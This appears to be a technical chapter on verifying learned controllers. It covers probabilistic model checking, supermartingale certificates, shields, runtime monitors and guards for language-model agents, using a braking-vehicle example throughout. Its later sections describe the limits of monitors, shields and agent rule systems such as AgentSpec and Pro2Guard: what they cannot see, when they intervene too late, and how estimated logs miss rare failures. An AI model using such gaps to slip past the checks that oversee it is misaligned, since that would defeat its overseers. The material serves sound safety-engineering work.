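### Almost certain arrival

If the model allows commands to fail but assigns no probability to failure, every command can fail and the vehicle can stay at 9 metres forever. This run is a lasso, and it is a counterexample to □◇(x ≤ 1.1), the requirement that the vehicle be at its goal infinitely often.

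Assigning probabilities to failures changes the verdict. The vehicle now arrives with probability 1, or "almost surely", although the model still permits the run in which it never moves. That run has probability 0, because the probability that the vehicle ignores the first n commands is 0.1ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows. Other runs also never arrive, but all of them contain at most six obeyed commands, and the probability of obeying at most six of n commands also tends to 0. The runs that never arrive therefore have probability 0 even when taken together.

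The probabilistic model doesn't need a separate fairness assumption. Its probabilities already imply that the vehicle obeys infinitely many commands, which we would have to assume in the nondeterministic model.

Han and colleagues explain that whether an event is almost sure in a finite chain depends only on which steps are possible, not on their exact probabilities. For example, the vehicle would still arrive almost surely if it ignored 999 commands out of 1,000. The system reaches its goal almost surely unless it can get to a state from which the goal is unreachable. One finite run to such a state is therefore enough to refute the requirement that the system reach its goal "with probability 1", but not the requirement that it do so "with probability at least 0.99".

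Infinite chains can behave differently. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) describes a casino that lends money without limit. A gambler wins or loses one dollar at a time, with even odds while solvent and slightly unfavourable odds while in debt. If the probability of winning while in debt is 0.45, a gambler who owes w dollars gets back to zero with probability (0.45/0.55)ʷ, which is about 82% for one dollar and 13% for ten. The gambler therefore always has some chance of becoming solvent again, but each fall into debt has an 18% chance of being permanent. With probability 1, the gambler eventually falls into debt and never gets out.

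### Safety and liveness for probabilities

The earlier definitions of safety and liveness apply to single runs, so they do not cover requirements on probabilities. Katoen, Song and Zhang (2014), in *Probably Safe or Live*, extend them by treating all of a system's runs, with their probabilities, as one branching tree. They prove that every property of such trees again splits into a safety part, which has finite counterexamples, and a liveness part, which does not.

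"At most 1% of runs ever crash" is a safety property, because a finite set of crashing runs can refute it. "At least 99% of runs eventually arrive" is a liveness property, because no matter how few runs have arrived by step k, the rest may still arrive later. Adding a deadline to this second property makes it a safety property, as in the non-probabilistic case.

A bounded search can prove some liveness requirements when the required probability is below 1. For example, the runs in which the vehicle arrives within ten steps have a total probability of 0.987, which proves that it eventually arrives with probability at least 0.98. But the search can't prove arrival with probability 1 just by adding up the probabilities of separate runs, however deep it goes.

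### Collecting runs with a SAT solver

Wimmer, Braitling and Becker (2009), in *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-time Markov Chains using Bounded Model Checking*, adapted the ordinary bounded search to collect runs. Their method works on finite chains and refutes requirements of the form "the system reaches a bad state with probability at most p":

1. Ignore the probabilities and ask a SAT solver for a run of k steps that ends in a bad state.
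2. Add the run's probability to a total, and add a constraint that stops the solver from returning the same run again.
3. Repeat until the total exceeds p. If the solver finds no more runs of length k, increase k by one.

If the requirement is false, the search always ends with a counterexample. If it is true, the total never exceeds p and the search continues until it reaches a preset depth.

Many of the runs differ only in how many times they repeat a loop, so the program stores each loop once and counts all its repetitions together. A loop with probability q multiplies a run's probability by 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q). In the braking example, the run with seven obeyed commands has probability 0.478. At each of its seven starting points, the vehicle may ignore commands any number of times, which is a loop with q = 0.1. The total probability is 0.478·(1/0.9)⁷ = 1. This one run with seven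 loops covers every way of arriving and so proves that the vehicle arrives almost surely, which a list of separate runs cannot do.

Loops helped greatly with the leader-election protocol. The aim was to show that four processes choosing between two identity numbers elect a leader with probability above 0.99. Without loops, the program collected 239,138 runs in two hours and reached only 0.980. With loops, it needed 8 runs, 64 loops and 0.23 seconds. Loops did not help with a protocol for signing contracts, where the probability of an unfair outcome is slightly above ½. For the largest version, with about 1.2 million states, showing that the probability exceeds ½ took 8,192 runs and 37 minutes.

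The plain SAT search does not account for a run's probability. Ábrahám and colleagues describe a later version that gives the solver the logarithms of the probabilities so that it can search for likely runs first.

None of these test cases contains a neural network. For a learned controller, each query would need a copy of the network for every step, and there might be thousands of queries. The method also requires each run to have a positive probability. If the drift has a smooth distribution over a range of values, every run has probability 0, so adding up the probabilities of individual runs gives 0.

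### Trained controllers whose commands sometimes fail

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) bounds the probability that a trained controller fails within k steps when its commands sometimes go wrong, for example by having no effect or being carried out twice. A single starting state gives only finitely many runs, but a range of starting states gives infinitely many, so the paper's algorithm, MOSAIC, groups states into boxes that each set a range for every variable.

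1. It splits the starting box into parts in which the network always picks the same action.
2. For each part and each possible fault, it computes a box that contains every possible next state.
3. It repeats this for k steps. If a box contains any failure state, the whole box counts as a failure.
4. The boxes form a finite Markov decision process, for which PRISM computes the highest probability of failure.

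The choices in this process represent where in the box the real state is. The computation uses the worst choice each time, so its result is an upper bound on the true probability of failure.

The bound may be much too high for some starting states. In the braking example, suppose one box contains all starting distances from 7 to 9 metres, and failure means missing the ten-step deadline. A vehicle at 7 metres only has to obey six commands, so it misses the deadline with probability 0.0016. But the box also contains 9 metres, so the bound for the whole box is 0.0128. Splitting the box at 7.4 metres lowers the bound for the nearer part to 0.0016. MOSAIC also splits starting boxes whose bounds are too high.

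Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on a pendulum and a cart-pole system, each with a network of three layers of 64 neurons. Each command had a 20% chance of taking effect twice. The longest runs they could check had seven steps. Checking the pendulum took about 50 minutes and up to 225,000 boxes, and the cart-pole about 30 minutes and 75,000 boxes. For part of the pendulum's starting region, the bound on the probability of failure was 0, so the controller cannot fail there within seven steps, whichever commands take effect twice. Splitting boxes enlarged this part.

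### Controllers that choose at random

Some controllers, such as the original Pensieve and DeepRM, choose their actions at random, with probabilities that the network computes.

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) extends the box method to such controllers. Because the probability of an action varies within a box, the method labels each step with a range of probabilities, such as "between 0.2 and 0.5". The result is an interval Markov decision process, in which the environment may pick any values in these ranges that add up to 1. If a range is too wide, the program splits the box. It can also replace the rectangular boxes with octagons or other shapes with slanted sides.

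The table shows some of the upper bounds on the probability of failure. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons.

| Task | Steps | Shapes and settings | Bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a ball bouncing | 20 | Rectangles | 0.63 | 30 |
| Keep a ball bouncing | 20 | Octagons | 0 | 33 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Rectangles, coarse | 0.62 | 29 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Octagons, fine | 0.031 | 152 |
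| Balance a pendulum | 6 | Rectangles | 0.057 | 71 |

The two rows for cruise control describe the same controller. The bound of 0.62 is therefore a result of shapes too coarse to prove a tighter one, and does not mean that the controller is likely to crash. The step counts are roughly the most the program could process in three hours.

One formula in the paper appears to be wrong. The network gives each action a score, and an action's probability is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all actions. An action's probability is therefore highest when its own score is as high as possible and the other scores are as low as possible. For the other actions, the paper's formula uses 1 minus the lowest score instead of the lowest score itself. With two actions whose scores are exactly 0 and −5, the first has probability 0.993, but the printed formula gives an upper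 bound of 0.002. This may be a misprint, but if the program uses the same formula, its bounds are not reliable.

### Estimating the probability by simulation

Statistical model checking simulates many independent runs and counts how many satisfy the requirement. Hoeffding's inequality shows how far the resulting fraction is likely to be from the true probability. With n runs, the chance that the error is ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

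n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error below 0.01 with 99% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.01, and the formula gives 26,492 runs. 99% confidence means that if we repeated the experiment many times, the estimate would be within 0.01 of the true probability at least 99% of the time. With 100 runs, the margin of error at the same confidence is 0.16. An estimate of the braking vehicle's ten-step arrival probability from 100 runs therefore could not distinguish 0.987 from 0.9.

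The number of runs does not depend on the size of the network or the number of state variables. Nobody has to write the controller as a formula either, so the method also suits systems that are too large for a solver, such as agents built on language models. But it has several limits:

- **Rare failures.** Estimating a probability to within one in a million takes about 2.6 trillion runs by this formula. Showing only that failures are rarer than one in a million takes fewer, about 4.6 million runs without a single failure.
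- **Endless runs.** A simulation has to stop at some point, so it does not show whether the vehicle arrives or crashes later.
- **Starting states and choices.** The estimate applies to one starting state, or to a stated distribution of them. It does not cover the worst start in a range, or an environment that picks its drift without any known probabilities.

The share of inputs on which a network makes a wrong decision can be smaller than the probability of failure in a run, because runs do not visit all inputs equally often. The ProVe tool of Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli computes this share, called the "violation rate", over a region of inputs. *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes it as an overestimate of the probability that the property fails in a real execution, but that does not follow. Suppose a braking controller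 makes wrong decisions only between 1 and 1.1 metres. The violation rate over the range from 1 to 9 metres is then 1.25%, although almost every run ends up between 1 and 1.1 metres.

### Functions that fall on average

Unlike simulation, a certificate can cover runs of every length. A ranking function must decrease at every step, which is too strict if commands can fail. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value, so it may rise or stay the same on some steps.

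For the unreliable braking vehicle, let V(x) = x − 1. An obeyed command halves V and a disobeyed one leaves it unchanged, so its expected next value is

0.9·½V + 0.1·V = 0.55V.

From 9 metres, the expected value of V after k steps is therefore 8·0.55ᵏ. A non-negative quantity with average m exceeds 0.1 with probability at most m/0.1, since otherwise its average would be higher than m. V is above 0.1 whenever the vehicle has not arrived, so the vehicle misses a k-step deadline with probability at most 80·0.55ᵏ.

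For seven steps the bound is above 1 and proves nothing. For ten steps it is 0.20, whereas the true probability is 0.013, and for 20 steps it is 0.0005. Since the bound tends to 0 as the number of steps grows, it also proves that the vehicle arrives almost surely. As with a ranking function, the solver needs only one copy of the network.

For safety, the main tool is Ville's inequality. If V is a supermartingale that is never negative, then

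probability that V ever reaches λ ≤ V(x₀)/λ,

where x₀ is the starting state. To see why, imagine stopping each run as soon as V reaches λ. The average of V over all runs still cannot exceed V(x₀), and the stopped runs alone contribute at least λ times their probability. If V is at least λ in every unsafe state, this bounds the probability of ever becoming unsafe, however long the system runs. A supermartingale used in this way is the probabilistic counterpart of a barrier certificate.

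Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, use a version with a much stronger bound. Take a function W that is at most η at the start, where η is negative, and at least 0 in every unsafe state. While W is at most 0, it must fall by at least ε per step on average, and its possible changes in one step must lie within an interval of length M. The probability of ever becoming unsafe is then at most

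exp(8·ε·η/M²).

This follows from Ville's inequality, because under these conditions exp(8·ε·W/M²) is a supermartingale until W rises above 0. It is at least 1 in every unsafe state and at most exp(8·ε·η/M²) at the start.

The main example is a number x that starts between 2 and 3. At each step it changes by a random amount, spread evenly between −2 and 1, and it stops changing if it passes 100. We can use W = x − 100. The average change is −½, so ε = ½, with M = 3 and η = −97. The probability that x ever passes 100 is therefore at most exp(−43.1), or about 2·10⁻¹⁹, which is too small a bound to establish with any feasible number of simulations.

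### Probabilities for any temporal formula

Henzinger and colleagues' certificate covers every formula of linear temporal logic, with any required probability p. Earlier supermartingale certificates either covered only simpler requirements, such as reaching a goal safely, or could prove only that a formula holds with probability 1.

The method runs the system alongside an automaton that visits its accepting states infinitely often only on runs that meet the requirement. It then splits the proof into a safety part and a liveness part, each with its own function:

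- The safety function works like W above. It shows that the system leaves a chosen set of states with probability at most 1 − p.
- The liveness function is never negative. Inside the chosen set it falls by at least a fixed amount on average, except in accepting states, where it may rise by a limited amount.

The second function ensures that, with probability 1, a run either leaves the set or visits accepting states infinitely often. Since a run stays in the set with probability at least p, it meets the requirement with at least that probability. In the example, x must be at or below 0 infinitely often. This can fail only if x passes 100, because otherwise x keeps drifting downwards.

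Henzinger and colleagues also automated the search for both functions. Their program assumes that the functions are polynomials and uses an SMT solver to find the coefficients. The system and its controller must also be described by polynomial inequalities. The experiments involved random walks, so they do not show how well the method would work on a trained network.

A requirement can hold even when no certificate of this kind exists. If a function is never negative and decreases by at least ε per step on average, the expected time to reach the goal is at most the function's starting value divided by ε. In the casino example, a solvent gambler eventually goes into debt with probability 1, but the expected time is infinite, so no such function exists.

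Abate and colleagues closed this gap for systems whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. They split any temporal logic formula into two kinds of problem, staying inside certain regions and reaching those regions almost surely. For the second kind, they used weaker conditions that some function always meets if the claim is true. Every formula that holds with probability 1 therefore has a certificate. If a formula holds with a lower probability, a certificate exists for any bound below that probability.

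Most learned controllers have real-valued states, which cannot be numbered in this way. The split still works for them, but the proof that a certificate always exists does not apply. Even where a certificate must exist, the theorem gives no practical way to find it.

### When the probabilities are unknown

All these methods except simulation need the probabilities of the environment's steps, which people usually have to estimate. If the braking vehicle obeys each command with a probability between 0.85 and 0.95, the chance of arriving within ten steps is between 0.950 and 0.999. An interval Markov decision process can represent this uncertainty. The range for obeying commands could come from a test of about 1,060 commands, which by Hoeffding's inequality gives the rate to within 0.05 with 99% confidence, so the final result also holds only with 99% confidence. Bacci and Parker mention another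 approach, which learns an approximate model of the environment from data and gives a guarantee with a stated confidence.

A range does not help if the model has the wrong structure. The braking calculation assumes that failures are independent. If instead one vehicle in ten has a broken actuator and never moves, while the others obey every command, vehicles still ignore 10% of commands on average. But the chance of arriving within seven steps is now 0.9 instead of 0.478, and the chance of ever arriving is 0.9 instead of 1.

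## What can be checked if the agent is still learning or is too large to encode?

A proof about a learned controller covers one set of weights, so it no longer applies once further training changes them. One option is to repeat the check after each round of training. Another is to prove something that does not depend on the weights, usually about a small program that sits between the controller and its environment and can block actions. This second approach also works for networks too large for a solver, including those in language-model agents.

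In the braking example, a small update can invalidate a proof. Without drift, the controller is safe with its output weight of ½. If an update raised that weight to 1.1, a vehicle 9 metres from the wall would move 1.1·8 = 8.8 metres in one step and end up 0.2 metres away. Every output weight w from 0 to 1 is safe, because the next distance is 1 + (1 − w)·(x − 1), which is at least 1 whenever the current distance x is. A proof for that whole range would still hold after any update that kept w within it, but ordinary training does not keep weights within a range.

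### Checking again after each round

Jin, Tian and colleagues, in *Trainify*, build the check into the training. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Divide the state space into boxes and train the network to choose one action per box. The network receives the limits of the box instead of the exact state.
2. For each box, compute where its action can lead from any state inside, and link the box to every box that this range overlaps.
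3. Check the requirements on the resulting finite transition system.
4. If a requirement fails, split the boxes where it fails and continue training on the smaller boxes.

Because the action is the same throughout a box, the checker runs the network once per box without encoding it. The network's size therefore hardly affects the checking time. In a task where a car must be driven to the top of a hill, checking that the car always gets there took about 27 seconds per round for a network with two layers of 16 neurons, and 29 seconds for two layers of 200. For conventionally trained networks of the same sizes, the verifier Verisig 2.0 took 46 seconds for the smaller and about an hour for the larger.

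The boxes also help with liveness. If every path through the boxes reaches the goal, so does every real run, including runs that never repeat a state. But a path that loops may be a false alarm. Suppose the braking controller moves the vehicle 0.75 metres closer from anywhere in the box from 2 to 3 metres. The next distance is between 1.25 and 2.25 metres, which overlaps the same box, so the vehicle appears able to stay there forever. If we split the box at 2.5 metres and the move stays the same, the nearer half leads to distances from 1.25 to 1.75 metres and the farther half to 1.75 to 2.25 metres. Neither half leads back to itself, so the false alarm disappears.

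Jin and colleagues tested 16 combinations of network and requirement on six control tasks with known physics. All 16 of their controllers passed. Verisig 2.0, which was run on conventionally trained controllers, verified 8 cases, gave no answer on 2, and did not support the requirement in the other 6. Simulation found violations in 3 of the 8 cases that Verisig 2.0 did not verify. The comparison is weak evidence of which verifier is better, since each one checked different controllers.

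A worked example in the paper contains an error, which would matter if the program made the same mistake. For a box with speeds from 0 to 0.02, the printed range for the next speed is −0.0035 to 0.0165, but the formula gives −0.0015 to 0.0189. The printed range therefore leaves out speeds that the car can reach.

The guarantee starts only when the loop ends, so it doesn't cover anything the controller does during training. The loop may also never end, because some systems, such as the braking vehicle with drift, have no safe controller. The number of boxes can grow quickly too. Halving a box along each of n variables produces 2ⁿ boxes, so Trainify splits only along the variables that the failed requirement mentions.

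### Building a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to protect a system while it is still learning. A shield is a program that blocks any action from which the environment could force a violation. The proof that the shield is correct doesn't depend on the network, so it still holds after every update to the network.

Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. When the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and 0 to 1 litre always flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The controller has to learn how to save energy, but the shield needs no model of the heater. Its construction has five steps:

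1. Write the safety requirement as an automaton, a small machine that follows the run and enters an error state if the requirement is violated.
2. Write a rough model of the environment that permits everything the real environment can do. Here it records the water level and the possible flows.
3. Combine the two into a game. At each step the environment chooses what happens to the water, and the controller then chooses whether the valve is open or closed. For the tank, the game has 602 states.
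4. Start with all the safe states and remove each one in which the environment can leave the controller with no action that stays in the set. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.
5. In each remaining state, allow only the actions that lead to another remaining state.

Step 4 resembles the backward search for an inductive invariant, except that the controller's action is not yet fixed. Step 4 keeps a state if at least one action is safe there, whereas the earlier search considered only the action that a fixed controller takes.

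The finished shield has to act several seconds before the tank could fill or run empty. It forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds and may let in 6 litres, so opening it at 94 litres could fill the tank. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank can lose 3 litres if the valve is closed for three seconds.

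Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always leaves at least one action available and blocks no more than necessary. For every blocked action, there is some environment, consistent with both the model and the run so far, in which that action has a positive probability of leading to a violation. The real environment may differ from that one, so the shield may block some actions that would have done no harm.

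Step 4 removes every state for the braking vehicle with a drift of up to 0.1 metres. The vehicle can drift from 0.5 metres to 0.4, from 0.6 to 0.5, and so on, and no action prevents this. A shield becomes possible if the vehicle can also reverse by 0.2 metres. Reversing gains at least 0.1 metres whatever the drift, so step 4 keeps every distance of 0.5 metres or more. At distance x, the shield allows a forward move of m metres only if x − m − 0.1 is at least 0.5. The vehicle can therefore stand still at 0.6 metres but has to reverse at 0.5.

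The shield can be placed before the learner, where it provides a list of permitted actions at each step. It can also be placed after the learner, where it lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones, so it works even with a controller that was already trained without a shield. With this second arrangement, the learner may keep proposing unsafe actions, either because a penalty did not completely train them away or because it receives the reward for the replacement action. The shield must therefore stay in place after training.

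The shield's guarantee depends on the model of the environment. If the water behaves in a way the model rules out, this counts as a win for the controller in the game, and the guarantee no longer holds from then on.

This kind of shield is also too strict for an environment with random failures. If the vehicle's reverse gear fails one time in ten, repeated failures could take it to the wall from any distance, so step 4 again removes every state, however unlikely such a run is. A shield for this vehicle has to limit the probability of a violation instead of ruling out violations entirely. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) concerns such shields, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines them with a learned model of the environment.

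### What a monitor can see

A monitor is simpler than a shield. It watches the run and raises an alarm or halts the system when it violates the requirement or is about to. It needs no access to the weights, so it works with any controller.

A monitor can detect violations of safety properties but not of liveness properties, because only safety violations show up in a finite part of a run. It can detect that "eventually reach the goal" has been satisfied once the vehicle arrives. For "reach the goal infinitely often", it can detect neither success nor failure.

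Fred Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor that can only watch a run and halt it can enforce only safety properties. If a requirement is not a safety property, some run violates it even though every finite beginning of that run could still be continued acceptably. A monitor that halts this run will also halt an acceptable run that begins the same way, while one that never halts it lets the violation through.

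Halting is not always enough for safety either. The braking vehicle drifts from 1 metre to 0.4 metres while its controller does nothing, so switching the controller off would not help. A monitor can prevent a violation only if it controls the events that cause the violation and intervenes while a safe action still exists. Steps 4 and 5 of the shield's construction ensure this.

### Replacing "eventually" with a deadline

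A monitor cannot detect endless waiting, so engineers enforce a limit on the wait instead. *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling* (Katz, 2020) does this with override rules. Each rule has a condition on the network's input, a condition on its output, and an action that replaces the network's choice when both conditions hold. The job scheduler DeepRM already had such a rule, because its network sometimes tried to start jobs that did not exist.

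Katz's rule counts how many times in a row a controller has made the same choice, so that it can force the controller to eventually try something new. After three identical choices, the rule blocks that choice once, and the controller takes the network's next-best action. In a version for Custard, a learned controller for Internet traffic, the rule blocks an output for one round if the inputs and output have stayed the same for the previous ten. This turns "eventually does something else" into "does something else by the eleventh round", which is a safety property.

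The new requirement only partly addresses the designer's concern that Custard might never raise its sending rate on a steady connection. It forces Custard to choose a different action, but that action could be to lower the rate. The requirement also never applies if the measured delays vary slightly from round to round, because the inputs are then never identical.

Katz also suggests blocking the repeated choice at random with a small probability. At 1% per round, the choice is still eventually blocked with probability 1, and within 459 rounds with probability 99%, but there is no longer a fixed deadline.

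Rules that restrict a network's actions can conflict. Suppose a network has two actions, and one rule requires action 2 for certain inputs while another forbids it after three uses in a row. If those inputs keep coming, the rules block both actions at the fourth decision, and the system stops. A model checker can search for such deadlocks in advance. For this search, Katz represents the network as a component that may choose any action at any time. This covers every choice the real network could make, so a proof that the rules never deadlock stays valid however the weights change.

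### Which requirements can be learned with a guarantee

A shield keeps a learner safe but doesn't ensure that it learns its task. The usual standard for a guarantee on the learning algorithm itself is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. The user chooses two small numbers, ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must find a policy whose chance of meeting the requirement is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs must grow at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

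Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that a linear temporal logic formula can be learned to this standard in every finite environment exactly when a fixed number of steps is enough to decide it. "Reach the goal within ten steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach the goal" and "never crash" do not. Safety properties are easier to verify and monitor than liveness properties, but they are no easier to learn to this standard.

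An environment with a starting state g and two actions shows why. One action leads to the goal h with probability p, and the other leads to a dead end q with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays in g and can try again. An agent that always picks the right action reaches h with probability 1, and one that always picks the wrong action never does. But the agent can only guess which action is right until it has seen a step out of g.

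The chance of seeing such a step in N attempts is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For any N, this is close to 0 if p is small enough. Yang and colleagues derive the lower bound

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.1, the agent needs at least 161 samples if p is 0.01, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p is unknown, no number of samples fixed in advance is guaranteed to be enough. The same problem arises for "never reach q" in this environment, because the agent cannot tell the safe action from the dangerous one until something happens.

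A deadline removes the difficulty. If p is one in a million, even the best policy reaches h within ten steps with a probability of only about 0.00001. A wrong guess therefore lowers the probability of reaching h by at most about 0.00001, far less than any reasonable ε. In general, a transition too rare to show up in the samples has little effect over a fixed number of steps, but it can determine the outcome of an unlimited run.

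Yang and colleagues extend the result to all other formulas by using runs that repeat a loop forever and whose verdict can still be reversed after any number of repetitions. For example, staying in g forever violates "eventually h", but a step to h after any number of rounds satisfies it. Every formula that no fixed number of steps can decide has such a run, and the two-action environment can be rebuilt around it. The theorem also covers algorithms that can sample any state and action without first reaching that state.

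Experiments with published learning algorithms were consistent with this. When Yang and colleagues lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001, the number of samples needed to find a policy within 0.1 of the best with probability 0.9 rose steeply.

### Guarantees that need more knowledge

Later results avoid the theorem by assuming something about the environment or by giving a weaker guarantee. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) assumes that the user knows the recurrence time T. Within T steps, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run enters a group of states that it will never leave and visits each of them twice. When this happens, the run's first T steps show what it will do forever.

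Their algorithm counts how often it has tried each action in each state. It treats any action it has not tried often enough as if it led straight to success, which makes the agent explore. The algorithm stops when the agent can no longer reach, within T steps, an action the algorithm has not tried often enough. The policy is then within 6ε of the best with high confidence, and the number of samples is polynomial in T and the other quantities.

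If T is unknown, the smallest positive transition probability p_min gives an upper bound for it:

T ≤ 2·|S|·log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|),

where |S| is the number of states. The bound grows very quickly. For ε = 0.05 and p_min = 0.1, it is about 22,000 steps with three states and about 740 billion with ten.

*Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) also uses a lower bound on p_min. It guarantees that the learner's total shortfall relative to the best policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode tends to zero.

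*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that needs no such knowledge. At stage k, it uses 1/2ᵏ as a guessed lower bound on p_min and sets both ε and δ to 1/2ᵏ. If p_min is 0.001, the guess is correct from stage 10 onwards. Eventually ε also becomes smaller than the gap between the best policies and the next best, so any policy within ε of the best is itself optimal. The failure probabilities, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. From some stage on, every policy the algorithm produces is therefore optimal.

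This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because nobody can tell when that stage has come. Its timing depends on p_min and the gap between policies, which are both unknown. An engineer who stops training on a given day has no guarantee for the policy in use that day.

These algorithms keep separate counts for each of finitely many states. None of the guarantees carries over to a network trained on real-valued observations.

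### How large a network can be checked

The 2026 verification competition gives an idea of current limits. Ladner and colleagues list the networks used in the competition, and some are shown here with their sizes. The tools did not settle every query about the networks.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that may vary |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller with a stability certificate | 275 | 6 |
| Controllers with safety certificates | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |
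| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 |

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to difficulty, which also depends on the query and on how the network was trained. Some queries about VGG-16 change a single pixel of one image, which leaves most of the network's behaviour fixed. The queries about safety certificates are hard even though the networks are tiny, because they cover a controller's whole state space. On six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, reached the 1,000-second limit on 5% of 60,000 queries, and on 14% of the queries for one of the classifiers.

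Nearly all of these queries apply the network once. A bounded check of a run applies the same network several times, and the competition's input format could not express such a query until the new version in 2026.

Language models are transformers, but the transformers in the table have only two or three layers, because their designers reduced them to make verification easier. The queries about them concern changes of at most 1/255 in the brightness of each pixel. A language model typically has billions of parameters and runs once for every word or word fragment it writes, so a formula for an answer of 500 fragments would need 500 copies of the model.

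### Agents built on language models

A language-model agent uses a language model to choose its next step, such as searching files, running a program or sending a message. These steps are tool calls, which ordinary software carries out. Nobody can encode the model itself, so checks apply to a smaller part of the system around it.

One possibility is to check a small network that filters the model's input. The competition's safeNLP benchmark contains two such filters. One recognises users who ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical questions. A separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which the filter, a network with 128 hidden neurons, classifies. For each sentence, the benchmark uses variants with typing errors, changed words and new phrasing to define a region, the smallest box around the resulting points. The verifier must show that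 the filter classifies every point in the box correctly. There are 1,080 such queries, each with a 20-second limit.

An UNSAT result covers infinitely many points, including all the generated variants, but not rephrasings that fall outside the box. It also does not verify what the chatbot replies once the filter has recognised the question.

We can also check the workflow. Suppose an agent can edit code, run tests and deploy the result, and must never deploy code that has changed since it last passed the tests. The workflow needs only two states, "tested" and "untested". Editing the code leads to "untested", passing the tests leads to "tested", and a rule blocks deployment in the "untested" state. As in Katz's deadlock check, we assume the language model can choose any tool call at any time. The requirement then holds for every model and every prompt, provided that the deployment tool is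 the only way to deploy. If the agent can also run arbitrary commands, the workflow has to include them. The proof does not cover the quality of the tests.

The property "the agent eventually deploys" fails in this workflow because a model that can choose any action could keep editing forever. A deadline works here too. If the surrounding program hands the task to a person after 50 tool calls, every task must end in deployment or a handover.

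AgentSpec, a rule language that Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun presented in 2025, enforces requirements on an agent's actions while the agent runs. Each rule specifies a triggering event, the conditions to test, and what to do if they hold, such as stopping the action or asking the user. The rules work like override rules and have the same limits. They cover only the events and conditions that someone wrote down, and a rule that checks only the current action may intervene too late.

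Pro2Guard tries to intervene before an agent reaches an unsafe state. It groups the agent's situations into a limited number of states and estimates a Markov chain over them from logs of past runs. While the agent works, Pro2Guard computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state from the current one and intervenes if that probability exceeds a threshold.

The accuracy of such a calculation depends on the logs. Suppose the deployment agent has visited some state 400 times and has never deleted a file by mistake there. The estimated probability of a deletion is 0, but a true rate of 1.1% per visit is still compatible with the logs at 99% confidence. At that rate, an agent that visits this state 20 times per task would delete a file by mistake in about a fifth of its tasks. The calculation also assumes that the next step depends only on the current state, but a language model's choice may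 depend on something it read much earlier.

An estimated chain describes the model that produced the logs. After a model update, the probabilities may change and the developers need new logs, but the rule against deploying untested code still holds.

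## What does a proof assume about the environment and the code?

An UNSAT answer proves that a formula has no solution. This result applies to a working controller only if the formula permits everything the environment can do, the program computes what the formula describes, the solver's answer is correct, and the requirement captures what the designers want. Each of these assumptions can fail, and some of the remedies are only partial.

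### Models that permit too much or too little

Without drift (D = 0), the braking vehicle never comes within half a metre of the wall. With a drift of up to 0.1 metres (D = 0.1), it can do so at the sixth step. Both verdicts are correct, but neither shows which model fits the real vehicle. If the model is wrong, the consequences depend on the direction of the error:

| The model permits | After UNSAT | After SAT |
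|---|---|---|
| Everything the real system can do, and perhaps more | The proof carries over | The violating run may be impossible |
| Only part of what the real system can do | The real system may still fail | The violating run is real |
| Some impossible steps, but not all the real ones | The real system may still fail | The violating run may be impossible |

A model in the first row is an over-approximation. The model used to verify Pensieve, the video streamer, belongs in the second row. Pensieve's measured throughput depends nonlinearly on the download time, and most network verifiers cannot express that relationship. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore fixed one of the two quantities in their queries, so their proofs cover only the values they fixed.

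Verifiers usually prefer an over-approximation and deal with spurious counterexamples as they arise:

1. Check the permissive model. If the answer is UNSAT, the real system meets the requirement too.
2. If the answer is SAT, compare the violating run with a more accurate model or with the real system.
3. If every step is possible, the violation is real.
4. Otherwise, change the model to exclude the impossible step, and check again.

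Suppose engineers examine the run 1, 0.9, 0.8, …, 0.4 and find that the brakes hold the vehicle still whenever the controller commands no movement. The step from 1 to 0.9 is then impossible, and in the refined model the vehicle drifts only if x is above 1. If x is above 1, the next distance is always more than 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If x is 1 or less, the vehicle doesn't move. The distances of 0.9 metres or more therefore form an inductive invariant, and the vehicle is safe forever. But this proof depends on the brakes, so it would not cover a vehicle that can roll down a slope.

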